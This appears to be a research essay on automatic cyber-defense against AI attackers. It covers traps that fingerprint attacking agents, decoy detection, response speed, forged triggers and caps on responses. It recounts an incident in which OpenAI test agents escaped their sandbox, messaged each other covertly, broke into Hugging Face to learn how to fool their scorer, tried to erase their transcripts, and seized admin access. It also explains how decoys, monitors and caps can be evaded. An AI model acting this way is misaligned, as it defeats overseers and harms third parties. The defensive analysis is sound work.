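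Another trap identifies the harness by how the software behaves. It keeps a request waiting for 150 seconds to see when the caller gives up, and it leaks three fake credentials in different formats, some of which certain harnesses shorten before the model sees them. The trap was correct in 92% of runs across four harnesses.

Six models then ran with an instruction to hide their identity and give a particular false name. They did so in 92% of runs. This table shows how often each method still found the right model:

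| Method | No instruction to hide | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| The name the agent gives | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style | 81% | 77% |
| The name if the defender has samples of that model's writing, otherwise the style | 100% | 79% |

This was a small test, with one trap and one kind of attack. The last method did well partly because the three false names all belonged to models the defender had no samples of. An attacker that named a model the defender had samples of would probably have fooled it. The defender could ignore names and rely on style, but the agents in this test were not told to disguise their style. A highly capable AI attacker could do so by having another model rewrite its notes or by writing its own harness.

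Even an accurate fingerprint identifies only the software, which many unrelated attackers may share. The tests covered 46 combinations of model and harness. If 500 unrelated agent attacks were spread evenly over these, about 11 would use each combination, and five related probes would hardly stand out among them. To link the probes, a pool would need to combine the fingerprint with other evidence, such as their timing.

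### Whether capable attackers recognize decoys

Pasquini and colleagues also checked whether the agents noticed the traps. Five models attacked both their trap, which asked for the agent's model name as part of its procedure, and a decoy containing hidden text that ordered the agent to state its model. All of the agents recognized the hidden order as a manipulation attempt, and in 12 of 21 usable runs they went on to call the server a trap. None gave its real model name to the decoy in 30 runs. Agents gave it to the other trap in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated that request as hostile during the attack.

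Pasquini and colleagues excluded 20 of the 60 runs from this comparison because the agents had looked up the server's name, which contained "trap". Agents that recognized the manipulation kept attacking but told their operator, and one added a warning for other agents. If copies of an attacking agent share such warnings while the defenders share nothing, each decoy works only once against the whole group.

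Other researchers have built attackers that look for decoys. Pasquini and colleagues report that an agent called Rouxii correctly identified freely available honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't. Xie and colleagues let agents skip suspected decoys.

How much this hurts the defender depends on when the intruder recognizes a decoy. In the example with 1,000 folders, an intruder that can spot 97% of the decoys by name, before opening anything, can open 100 folders with a 97% chance of escaping notice, up from 35%. If it has to open a decoy to recognize it, the chance stays at 35%, because opening the decoy sets off the alarm. An intruder that avoids suspicious-looking folders will also skip some real ones, which is good for the company.

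Rouxii's list of signs was probably so effective because anyone can download those honeypots and study them, just as anyone can buy a detector and test it in private. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns in a draft that decoys have to change as the attacking programs do. Pasquini and colleagues think decoys become less useful each time they are used, so they had Claude Opus 5 design new traps, run agents against them, ask those agents what gave the trap away and revise the design. They have published their code, so an attacker can also use it to train its agents to recognize the traps.

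## Speed on both sides

An alarm helps only if a response follows before the attacker has done harm that nobody can undo. Let D be the time from the attacker's first action until the defense detects it, R the time from detection until the response takes effect, and H the time the attacker needs to do lasting harm. The response prevents that harm only if

D + R < H

Suppose an automatic loop takes 2 minutes from start to finish, while a loop in which a person approves each response takes 60:

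| Time the attacker needs | Automatic loop, 2 minutes | Human approval, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | in time | in time |
| 20 minutes | in time | too late |
| 1 minute | too late | too late |

Pre-delegation helps only against the 20-minute attack. Against the other two, an automatic rule exposes the company to false alarms without any benefit.

As attackers get faster, pre-delegation therefore becomes more valuable up to a point and then useless. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year, of which 50 would take human intruders ten hours, 30 would take two hours and 20 would take half an hour. The defense detects all of them, and AI speeds up every attack by the same factor. As in the invented year, each stopped attack saves 10 units and false alarms cost 100 units in total. The baseline is the 60-minute loop, because people still respond when the automatic rule is off.

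| Attacker's speed | Stops with human approval | Stops with the automatic loop | Yearly value of pre-delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 100 | +100 |
| 4 times human | 50 | 100 | +400 |
| 20 times human | 0 | 80 | +700 |
| 100 times human | 0 | 50 | +400 |
| 400 times human | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The fall at the end is steeper here than it would be in practice, because many attacks do their harm gradually. If an intruder is copying 240 gigabytes at one gigabyte a minute, the automatic loop limits the loss to 2 gigabytes and the human loop limits it to 60. If the intruder copies 60 times faster, the human loop saves none of the data, but the automatic loop still saves half.

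An attacker also can't speed up every step. It may have to wait for an administrator to log in, or for a program that runs once a night. If such waits make up 30 minutes of a four-hour attack, even an attacker that thinks infinitely fast needs 30 minutes, and a 2-minute response loop that detects the attack will always finish first. Defenders can also add waits, for example by giving a new administrator account no powers for its first hour. This annoys honest staff, but a wait that applies to everybody has no trigger for an attacker to evade or forge.

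Pre-delegation shortens only the response time, R. If a company takes three hours to detect an intrusion, cutting the response from 58 minutes to a few seconds won't help against an attack that takes two hours.

### What speed does for a forger

Suppose an attacker successfully forges one trigger a minute, and people need an hour to understand what is happening and switch the defense off. By then, 60 responses have fired. The company loses 0.5 units per response, or 30 units in total, as much as it would lose from three successful attacks. Ten copies of the attacker working in parallel would set off 600 responses, and the company would lose 300 units. The number of responses is the rate of forgery multiplied by the time people need to switch the defense off, so it grows with the attacker's speed unless the company runs out of machines to disconnect or has set a response cap.

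Repairs take longer than the forgery did. If a technician needs 15 minutes to check and reconnect each laptop, 60 laptops take 15 hours.

The attacker may also want the company to turn the rule off. The company is then back to the 60-minute loop, and a 20-minute attack that the rule would have stopped succeeds. The manager may still have been right to turn it off, since the company loses 30 units an hour with the rule on and 10 from the attack. But sixty forged triggers in an hour are very easy to notice, and a company that knows it is under attack can put staff on watch or switch to a milder response instead of none.

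### Automatic systems that set each other off

One forged trigger can cause many responses if each response triggers the next. Suppose five servers share 375 requests a second, 75 each, and a safety rule removes any server handling more than 90. If an attacker uses a forged trigger to remove one server, the other four must handle about 94 each, so the rule removes them too and the website goes down.

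If each response sets off k more on average, one forged trigger leads to 1/(1 − k) responses in total. That is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, so at 0.9 the sixty forged triggers above would lead to 600 responses. When k is 1 or more, only the number of machines limits the average chain. A company can look for such chains in its own systems by taking one server offline when traffic is low and watching the rest. Chains that run through several companies are much harder to find, because nobody can test all the rules together.

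The US stock market went through a cascade of this kind on May 6, 2010, with no AI attacker involved. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes what happened. At 2:32 p.m., a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

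High-frequency traders' programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The extra trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster into a falling market.

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which the price steadied and recovered. In individual shares, however, automatic pauses destabilized prices. Many firms' trading systems stopped by themselves when prices moved too far, and some firms then withdrew from the market. With so few buyers and sellers left, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share.

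Each firm sensibly paused to protect itself, but together the pauses removed the buyers everyone needed. The exchange's pause worked better because it stopped everyone in that market at once.

The regulators' report did not attribute the crash to a manipulator, but in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Other traders' programs react to such orders, so the orders work much like forged triggers. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

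### How fast intrusions and responses are

Most figures for the speed of intrusions come from companies that sell protection against them. The 48-minute average that IAPS cites comes from one such vendor, CrowdStrike, which reported a fastest case of 51 seconds. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* (2026) describes an intrusion on May 10, 2026 that was reported by Sysdig, another vendor. The intruder got in through a flaw in a data-analysis program, and AI agents seem to have led everything after that. The intruder stole the contents of a database in under an hour and spread its traffic over 11 internet addresses, so a rule that blocked one address per alert might have had to fire 11 times.

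OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion contains times that don't come from a security vendor, though the company was describing its own failure:

| Interval | Time | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| First compromised machine to the second, on average | 48 minutes | CrowdStrike, vendor |
| First sign of activity to reading an internet provider's customer records | 7 minutes | Microsoft, vendor |
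| Entry to stolen database | under 1 hour | Sysdig, vendor |
| Upload of a rigged file to Hugging Face's first leaked secrets | 3 minutes | OpenAI |
| First command on Hugging Face's servers to administrator-level access in several clusters | under 13 hours | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's alert of July 19 to the first stopped test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | OpenAI |

The three minutes don't include the preparation. The agents had spent more than an hour on the rigged file and had found working Hugging Face passwords the day before. Hugging Face could have seen little of this. Attackers can do much of their slow work out of the defender's sight, so the part of H that a defender can use is often shorter than the whole attack.

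Vendors advertise automatic containment within minutes, but independent measurements from real intrusions are hard to find. Hammar and Stadler's learned rule took about a minute, but only on a test network. Two minutes is therefore a reasonable guess, not a measured average, for how long a good automatic loop takes once it has detected the attack.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on keeping the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

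The agents found one another through a shared store of software packages, where they left messages in the names of folders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) read transcripts at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

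Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, as Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes from its technical timeline. They run from July 9 to July 13 and average 2.7 a minute. The main events, in UTC, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert shows agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to the test and let the test continue. |
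| July 5 | After heavy agent traffic has crashed the package store, staff find that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt store goes online. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store. |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns its own secrets to the agents. |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server. |
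| July 11, 17:58 | Agents hold cloud credentials from several servers. |
| July 13, 14:14 | Hugging Face records the last action. |
| July 19, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI shows unusual use of internal accounts. |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the test runs. |

#### Detection

Automated tools detected the agents at both companies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model that sorts security alerts with linking several weak signals to one attack. July 11 was a Saturday, and about 46 hours passed between the first command and the last. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the signal in this attack did not reach anyone that quickly.

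OpenAI's tools raised an alert two weeks before the agents ran anything on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An automatic rule that stopped any test run whose agents scanned the network would probably have ended this run on June 27. It would also stop some runs whose hacking agents were only doing their assigned work, but restarting a test is easy, so I think the rule would have been worthwhile.

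OpenAI also says that its new monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but the company reached this conclusion already knowing what to look for.

#### The responses and what the agents did next

People took the containment steps the two companies describe. On July 5 and 6 OpenAI closed the routes it knew the agents had used, but this stopped them only until they found others. OpenAI's hacking tests resumed on July 7, and shortly after midnight agents were on the internet again. They later found and exploited more previously unknown flaws in the same package store.

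Hugging Face saw the same persistence. The agents worked from temporary machines that kept disappearing. Each time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, they downloaded their tools again and took on a new identity. When one route to the internet closed, they tried another. Hugging Face could legally act only on its own systems, while the agents operated from other people's machines and accounts.

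noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) notes that the last recorded action came after Hugging Face's security team cut network access. But the cut doesn't explain most of the decline in activity. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. A rogue AI with its own computers would not have had that limit.

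On July 19, agents from OpenAI's tests were inside the company's own infrastructure. An alert came at 12:03. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they controlled the machine running their container, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts in all and disabled 311 folders that the agents had used for messages.

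The 60-minute loop from the start of this section would have ended those runs at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the secrets. OpenAI's staff took over five hours because they first had to work out what the alert meant, and nobody had told them what to do while they were unsure. So this case doesn't show that people are too slow to approve responses.

OpenAI now expects its on-call staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building a system that automatically ends a test when nobody answers the alert in time. That would be a pre-delegated response triggered by an unanswered alert, and anyone able to raise alerts at night could use it to halt OpenAI's experiments. The tradeoff looks good for OpenAI because a needless response would only delay an experiment, but using the same rule on a hospital's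 servers would need much more thought.

#### Whether the agents abused an automatic defense

OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosure contain no case of an agent deliberately setting off an automatic defense to harm the defender. This is weak evidence that capable agents won't do so, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, which disrupting Hugging Face would not have helped them do, and there were few automatic responses for them to set off.

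The closest example in the record involves the agents' containers, which sometimes restarted automatically and wiped the latest part of an agent's transcript. Some agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for having seen the answer, so they tried to cause a restart. Others built a monitor that reported waves of restarts to the message board. Some volunteered to crash their own target programs, hoping the system would automatically load an easier version the group had prepared. An agent that crashed its target would almost certainly fail its own task, but the others would learn from the result.

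Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that any of this had worked by July 13, although a successful reset would have erased some of its own traces. The agents reasoned as a forger would, even though the resets weren't a defense. They were also willing to lose individual copies to find out how the system reacted, which is a much smaller sacrifice for them than losing members would be for a human gang.

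#### The filter that blocked the investigators

One automatic defense did block the defenders, though the agents did not trigger it. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face needed a language model to read the log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

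The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost, and a company without the computers and staff to run its own model would have lost more. The filters had raised a false alarm during the incident, while the attacking agents ran without the filters that OpenAI applies to its public products. Hugging Face advises companies to test a model they can run themselves before they need one, but it doesn't conclude that providers should drop their filters. Providers could also give known incident responders access in advance, so that their access wouldn't depend on the filter's judgment.

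An attacker could cause this false alarm deliberately by filling the log with material that makes commercial models stop. Real attacks already contain such material, so the attacker would hardly have to change anything.

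## Limiting the damage a triggered response can do

A company that can't prevent forged triggers can still limit beforehand how much harm they do. The bluntest way is to cap the number of responses. Suppose the software that disconnects suspicious laptops can do so at most 20 times a week, and after that only raises alarms for people to act on. If a needless response does 0.5 units of harm, as in the invented year, forged triggers can do at most 10 units of harm a week.

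An attacker can use up the cap first. It forges 20 triggers, the software disconnects 20 harmless laptops, and the real attack then meets no automatic response. The company is where it would be with the response switched off, minus the damage from 20 disconnections. For any one week,

V ≥ −N × d

where N is the cap and d is the most damage a single response can do. A clever attacker can reduce the number of real stops to zero and make every response hit something harmless, but it can't make the software respond more than N times. The bound is therefore the same for a bored teenager and a highly capable AI attacker.

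In the invented year, the response is worth 500 units, or about 9.6 a week. A week in which attackers exhaust the cap leaves the company 10 units below the baseline and almost 20 below an ordinary week. Attackers could do this in 25 weeks of the year before the response became a net loss in the 26th, and someone would surely have changed the rule by then. In other weeks the cap rarely blocks a response, because 60 stops and 200 false alarms a year come to only five responses a week.

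The company has to use the worst case for d, since the attacker picks the machines. Disconnecting an average laptop may do 0.5 units of damage, but if disconnecting each of the 20 machines the company can least spare does 15 units, the bound rises from 10 units to 300.

### When the bound fails

The cap holds only if the attacker can't change it. On July 19, agents from OpenAI's tests created an administrator account inside the company's infrastructure, and an intruder with that kind of access could raise a cap or reset the count. A company can keep the count on a separate machine and require two people to change the cap, though this delays raising the cap in an emergency. If the count restarts every Monday, an attacker can forge 20 triggers just before midnight on Sunday and 20 more just after. Counting triggers over the previous seven days prevents this.

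Multiplying N by d assumes that the twentieth response does no more damage than the first. Suppose three servers handle a shop's payments, and each can carry half the load. Losing one doesn't affect sales, losing two cuts them in half, and losing all three stops them. The shop needs a limit on how many can be offline at once. Cluster API's *Configure a MachineHealthCheck*, the manual for a tool that replaces failed servers, describes such a rule for the servers that coordinate the others. The tool replaces them one at a time and never removes so many that the rest fall short of a majority.

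Damage also compounds when one response triggers another. If disconnecting a laptop makes a second system lock the user's account, and that system counts its responses separately, 20 forged triggers cause 40 responses. The cap has to count both kinds, which is difficult when different vendors make the two systems.

Staff may also stop fewer attacks by hand than they used to, because they have moved to other work, as with the night shift, or have lost the skill. If they used to stop one a week and now stop none, the company loses 20 units instead of 10 in a week when the response reaches its cap. Switching the response off for a day every few months would keep staff in practice, but more attacks could get through that day. It is cheaper to have the software wake somebody when it reaches the cap, because 20 responses in a week that normally has five are strong evidence of a problem, whether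 or not the triggers are real.

In a genuine mass attack, the cap does harm by leaving infected laptops connected. Suppose malware infects 200 laptops in one night and each disconnection prevents 2 units of harm. The software prevents 40 units with a cap of 20 disconnections and 200 units with a cap of 100. The higher cap also raises the most harm that forged triggers can do from 10 units to 50. It therefore prevents 160 more units in an outbreak and risks 40 more in a forgery. The higher cap is worthwhile if genuine outbreaks happen more than a quarter as often as attempts to exhaust the cap, but few companies know how often either happens.

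An attacker can also exhaust the cap before releasing the malware, and then the software saves nothing at either setting. The company could give each of ten departments its own cap of two, so that the attacker has to forge triggers in all of them, but then the software could make only two disconnections during a real outbreak in one department. Or the software could switch to a milder response after the twentieth disconnection, such as asking for a second proof of identity, but that response would need its own, higher cap.

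Cluster API's check for ordinary servers uses a cut-off instead of a quota. With the limit set to 2, it replaces one or two failed servers, but if a third fails it replaces none of them. This makes sense when a shared fault, such as a broken network link, makes healthy servers look dead. But an attacker can switch off automatic repair by making three servers look dead. An attacker who makes only two look dead at a time stays within the limit, so the tool could keep replacing servers for as long as the attack continues.

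### Smaller, shorter and better-supported responses

Reducing d lowers the bound and gives forgers less to gain. Commercial products do this partly by narrowing what a response affects. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Defender security products can cut off suspicious devices, block internet addresses and suspend user accounts without anyone's approval. Defender can also leave an account active and block it only on machines that run Defender's software. This does less harm to a wrongly suspected employee, but an intruder with the employee's password may still be able to read their email from a machine without that software.

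Customers can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses from the response, so that a forger can't trigger it against the ones whose loss would do the most harm. Microsoft advises against this because it weakens the protection, and an intruder that learns which machines are exempt can hide on them. Exemption is probably still right for a machine if disconnecting it would do more harm than an attack on it, provided that people watch it closely.

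Responses can also expire, as Defender's isolation of a device does. If a needless disconnection does 0.5 units of damage because it lasts four hours, one that ends after an hour does about 0.125, and a cap of 20 responses a week then limits the damage to 2.5 units a week. An attacker can forge the trigger again when the isolation ends, but that uses up another of the 20 responses. However, a real intruder can simply wait for the isolation to end, so it should last longer than people need to examine the case. If human review takes 60 minutes, two hours of isolation would be safer than one.

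More damaging responses need stronger evidence. Let p be the probability that the attack is real and h the harm the response then prevents. The response is worthwhile if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × d, which means that p must be greater than d/(d + h). Here are three invented examples:

| Response | Damage if needless | Harm prevented if the attack is real | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
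| Ask for a second proof of identity | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Disconnect the laptop | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| Close the website to everyone | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Collecting more evidence takes time, which helps a fast attacker. A forger good enough to fake 80% certainty can trigger the most damaging response on the list, so graduated responses work best against poor forgers. A good forger can also satisfy the two-of-three rule if its channels share a flaw. A company can require a person's approval for the most damaging responses and accept the delay.

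Microsoft says that Defender maintains at least 99% confidence for these actions, meaning its detectors are wrong about once in 100 times or less often. It first runs new detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually. The 99% figure is Microsoft's own and comes from the attacks its customers faced. If a company has 99 correct responses and one mistake, and a forger triggers 20 more responses with convincing fakes, the share of correct responses falls to 82.5%. Microsoft's overview does not describe a cap on responses.

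### Undoing a response

Defender's customers can reverse all of its automatic responses. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can re-enable an account or release a device from a control page once they finish investigating. An intruder that takes over a staff member's account can release the devices it has compromised, so the undo function needs as much protection as the cap.

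Undo can also make automatic repair work better. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that repairs online services and records the state of anything it is about to change. After each attempt, the system scores the severity of the fault as a weighted sum of alerts, broken service promises and lost capacity, and it reverses the whole attempt if the score has risen. It refuses actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

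With GPT-4o, the system solved 9 of 13 repair problems. It solved 3 when it retried without undoing the previous attempt's changes, and 2 when it had only one attempt. Retries raised the average time from just over a minute to about 13.5 minutes, which is too slow against many attacks.

These tests had no attacker. Hostile software that sets off no alerts would leave the score unchanged, so the system would keep it. An attacker could also set off alerts during a good repair to make the system reverse it. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, partly because some changes affect outside services.

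Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded its earlier state in full, whoever reverses the change must have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They sort the actions of AI agents into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
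| No effect | Nothing | Act freely |
| Restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | People, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Not possible | Never act without a person |

The budget approved in advance is a form of response cap. But Waghmare and Sufi count changes to access or availability as hard to recover from, so a person would have to approve each account lock and laptop disconnection, and the system could not be authorized in advance to make them. This seems too strict for a disconnection that ends after two hours, since the harm it does is small and known. Their labels are also drafts, and when Sufi rated 148 tools again with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the earlier ones.

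Their experiments also showed that undo can destroy work. In eight trials, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited it afterwards, and the system then restored its saved copy. In every trial, the restored file matched the original and the later edit was lost. A method that merges changes kept the later edit in the four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to sort out in the four where they overlapped. So if an automatic response restores files from a backup, an attacker who forges its trigger can erase whatever staff have written since the backup.

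Undo records also take up space. *enclawed* (2026) describes a framework for AI assistants that keeps these records in memory, using up to half of the computer's total by default. Once the framework drops a record to make room, it can no longer reverse the action recorded there. An attacker that provokes enough responses could therefore make an earlier one permanent, unless the cap on responses is low enough for all the records to fit.

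Few AI agents have any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to reverse actions, and even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the agent's own system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that reviewing requests to undo actions could take a lot of labor. It also raises the problem of moral hazard, since an operator has less reason to prevent an agent's mistakes if someone else pays to undo them.

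### A fixed list of permitted actions

If an AI agent chooses the response, d has no clear maximum until the operator limits what the agent can do. Agents make damaging mistakes even without an attacker. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), one system in commercial use had a reported 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year, and all such reports come from the companies that built the agents.

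*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model can choose from only six actions. It can block an internet address, stop a program, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script prepared in advance. The model names an action and a target, and ordinary software writes the command. Before the command runs, that software checks that the action is on the list, that the target has the right form, and that the command uses only approved programs and contains no dangerous characters. Installing the hostile software that Pasquini and colleagues' forged records recommended isn't on the list, so no log entry could make the model do it unless one of the prepared scripts allowed it.

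The checks cover only the form of the target, not whether blocking it is a good idea. A business partner's address would pass, so an attacker could still forge attacks from it to get it blocked. The list also allows file deletion, which the company can't reverse without a backup. These limits make the model safer and still let it contain an attack, but they prevent it from patching a flaw or reversing a bad configuration. Koutidis and colleagues say those repairs would need a longer list or a person's approval.

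The first of two tests of the design measured a filter that screens log entries before the model reads them. With 200 hostile and 1,000 harmless entries, the filter raised the share of hostile entries caught from 25% to 94.5% and blocked one harmless entry by mistake. The median time per entry rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The hostile entries came from public collections of harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safety rules, some of them disguised. They didn't include the plausible false facts that fooled the repair agents, so the 94.5% is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch that attack.

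The second test ran three simulated attacks, which produced 54 alerts and 41 proposed actions. In the password-guessing attack, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. In another, it proposed stopping a program but took the target from the wrong field, and the check on the target's format would have rejected it. In the third, which used a stolen account, it proposed blocking an address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

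All 41 proposed actions waited for a person's approval and none took effect, so the test shows what the model would propose but not how the system behaves when it acts by itself. The model took 19 to 58 seconds to propose an action after an alert, which is fast enough for a two-minute loop without human approval. The design also limits the number of actions per cycle and sets a waiting time before a rule can act on the same target again. The published results don't test either limit, and a forger could get around the waiting time by choosing a new target.

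This gap between proposing and acting is common. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents that run networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for those that make changes.

### The same defense in many companies

A company's cap limits only that company's loss. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash on Buggy Security Content Update* puts CrowdStrike's customers at about 29,000. If they all used the same automatic response with a cap of 20 a week, an attacker that found one way to forge its trigger could cause 580,000 responses in a week. No company would lose more than 10 units, but together they would lose 290,000. The harm would probably be greater, because companies depend on one another. A hospital that loses its computers can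 send patients to the next hospital, but not if that one has lost its computers too.

On July 19, 2024, a shared defense failed in thousands of organizations at once with no attacker involved. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent a routine update that changed what its security software looks for on customers' Windows machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new rules checked 21 values but the software supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and because part of it runs in the core of Windows, Windows crashed too. The tests had never caught the mismatch because earlier rules accepted anything as the 21st value.

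CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already hit 8.5 million machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* reports that the outage disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that under 1% of Windows machines were affected, so the damage depended much more on who ran the software than on how many did. By July 29, ten days after the update, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online.

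A fault in the detection rules crashed the machines without any response firing, so the outage is better evidence about the risk of shared software than about forged triggers. A response cap in each company would not have helped, because there were no responses for it to limit.

CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them. This limits the damage from a bad rule, but most customers have to wait for each new rule while attackers may already be using the method it detects. Staged release also doesn't protect against forged triggers for a rule that all customers already have.

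The vendor could cap automatic responses across all its customers, for example by stopping them after 10,000 in a week. An attacker could then reach the cap by forging 20 triggers at each of 500 customers, and the other 28,500 would lose their automatic response although nobody had attacked them. It may be better to require stronger evidence from every customer once the total looks unusual. Attackers could still slow down every customer's defense, but they couldn't switch it off.

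### Responses that reach other people's systems

The bound is of little use when a single response can do enormous harm. Suppose that disabling a server in another country prevents 100 units of harm if the attacker runs it, but does 1,000 units of damage if it is a hospital's server that the attacker has hijacked. Even if the defender is limited to one response, the bound is −1,000. The defender should act only if it is more than about 91% sure that the server is the attacker's own, and a forger will try to make it that sure.

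The other measures don't help much either. Expiry doesn't work if the owner needs days to restart the server. Undo fails all three of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements, because the defender has no full record of the server's earlier state and no authority to restore it, and outsiders have already felt the effects. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that saves a system's state before any destructive action, but the design can guarantee reversal only inside the operator's own systems. The paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that nobody can undo physical harm and suggests preventing the actions that cause it or compensating the victims.

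Much of the damage also falls on someone other than the defender. A company that calculates V from its own losses would leave out the hospital's losses, except for what it might pay in a lawsuit, and would act on weaker evidence than it should. The owner of the disabled server may also have automatic defenses, which could treat the response as an attack and strike back. The first company's cap doesn't cover those responses.

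A defender can still prepare everything except the final step. It can agree on contacts with hosting companies in advance and have software draft the request to take a server offline, with the evidence attached. The hosting company can then examine the machine before it acts. This review takes at least an hour, so if an attack does its harm in 20 minutes, the defender has to rely on protections inside its own network. Global emergency measures against a rogue AI, such as shutting down data centers, are the extreme case, because a needless response would harm millions of people and nobody can rehearse it at full scale.

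## Capability gaps and the balance of power

A response cap limits the damage from forged triggers no matter how capable the attacker is. The optimists' argument also requires the defenders to stop the rogue AI, and whether they can depends on how the two sides compare. The first rogue AIs may not be ahead of the defenders. Otto and SammyDMartin argue that a model whose developer will replace it within months could attempt a takeover that would probably fail, because it would be deleted if it waited.

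### Equal sides, and defenders who test their own rules

An equally capable attacker still chooses when and where to strike, and it needs only one opening. The defender's strongest countermeasure is to have an AI as good as the attacker's look for ways to evade or forge the trigger before a new response is switched on. This tester can read the source code, knows the company's settings and can fail repeatedly without alerting anyone. An attacker can test a bought copy of the defense software, but it lacks those settings.

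The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks doing something similar with a test copy of its own research platform. The models found several real problems, including a configuration mistake that would have let attackers impersonate other users. If an organization that specializes in AI hacking missed this, ordinary companies have probably missed more.

Private testing has practical limits, though. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested AI agents that tune Microsoft's Defender on a practice network of eight machines. Each simulated attack took one to two hours, so one network can run about 100 a week. Defender for Endpoint has more than 100 basic settings, which would give about 10³⁰ combinations even if each setting were only on or off. A company can test its actual settings and some alternatives, but not every combination.

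How much testing helps depends on whether the two sides find the same flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a superior defender that finds and fixes a million flaws and an inferior attacker that knows only a thousand. The attacker has a way in if even one of its thousand is missing from the defender's million, but not if the defender has found them all.

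Suppose a company's rules contain 200 flaws that can be abused. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a, and the company finds and fixes each with probability b. If the searches are independent, the attacker is left with 200 × a × (1 − b) usable flaws on average. If the better searcher finds every flaw the worse one finds, the attacker is left with an average of 200 × (a − b) if a is greater than b, and none otherwise.

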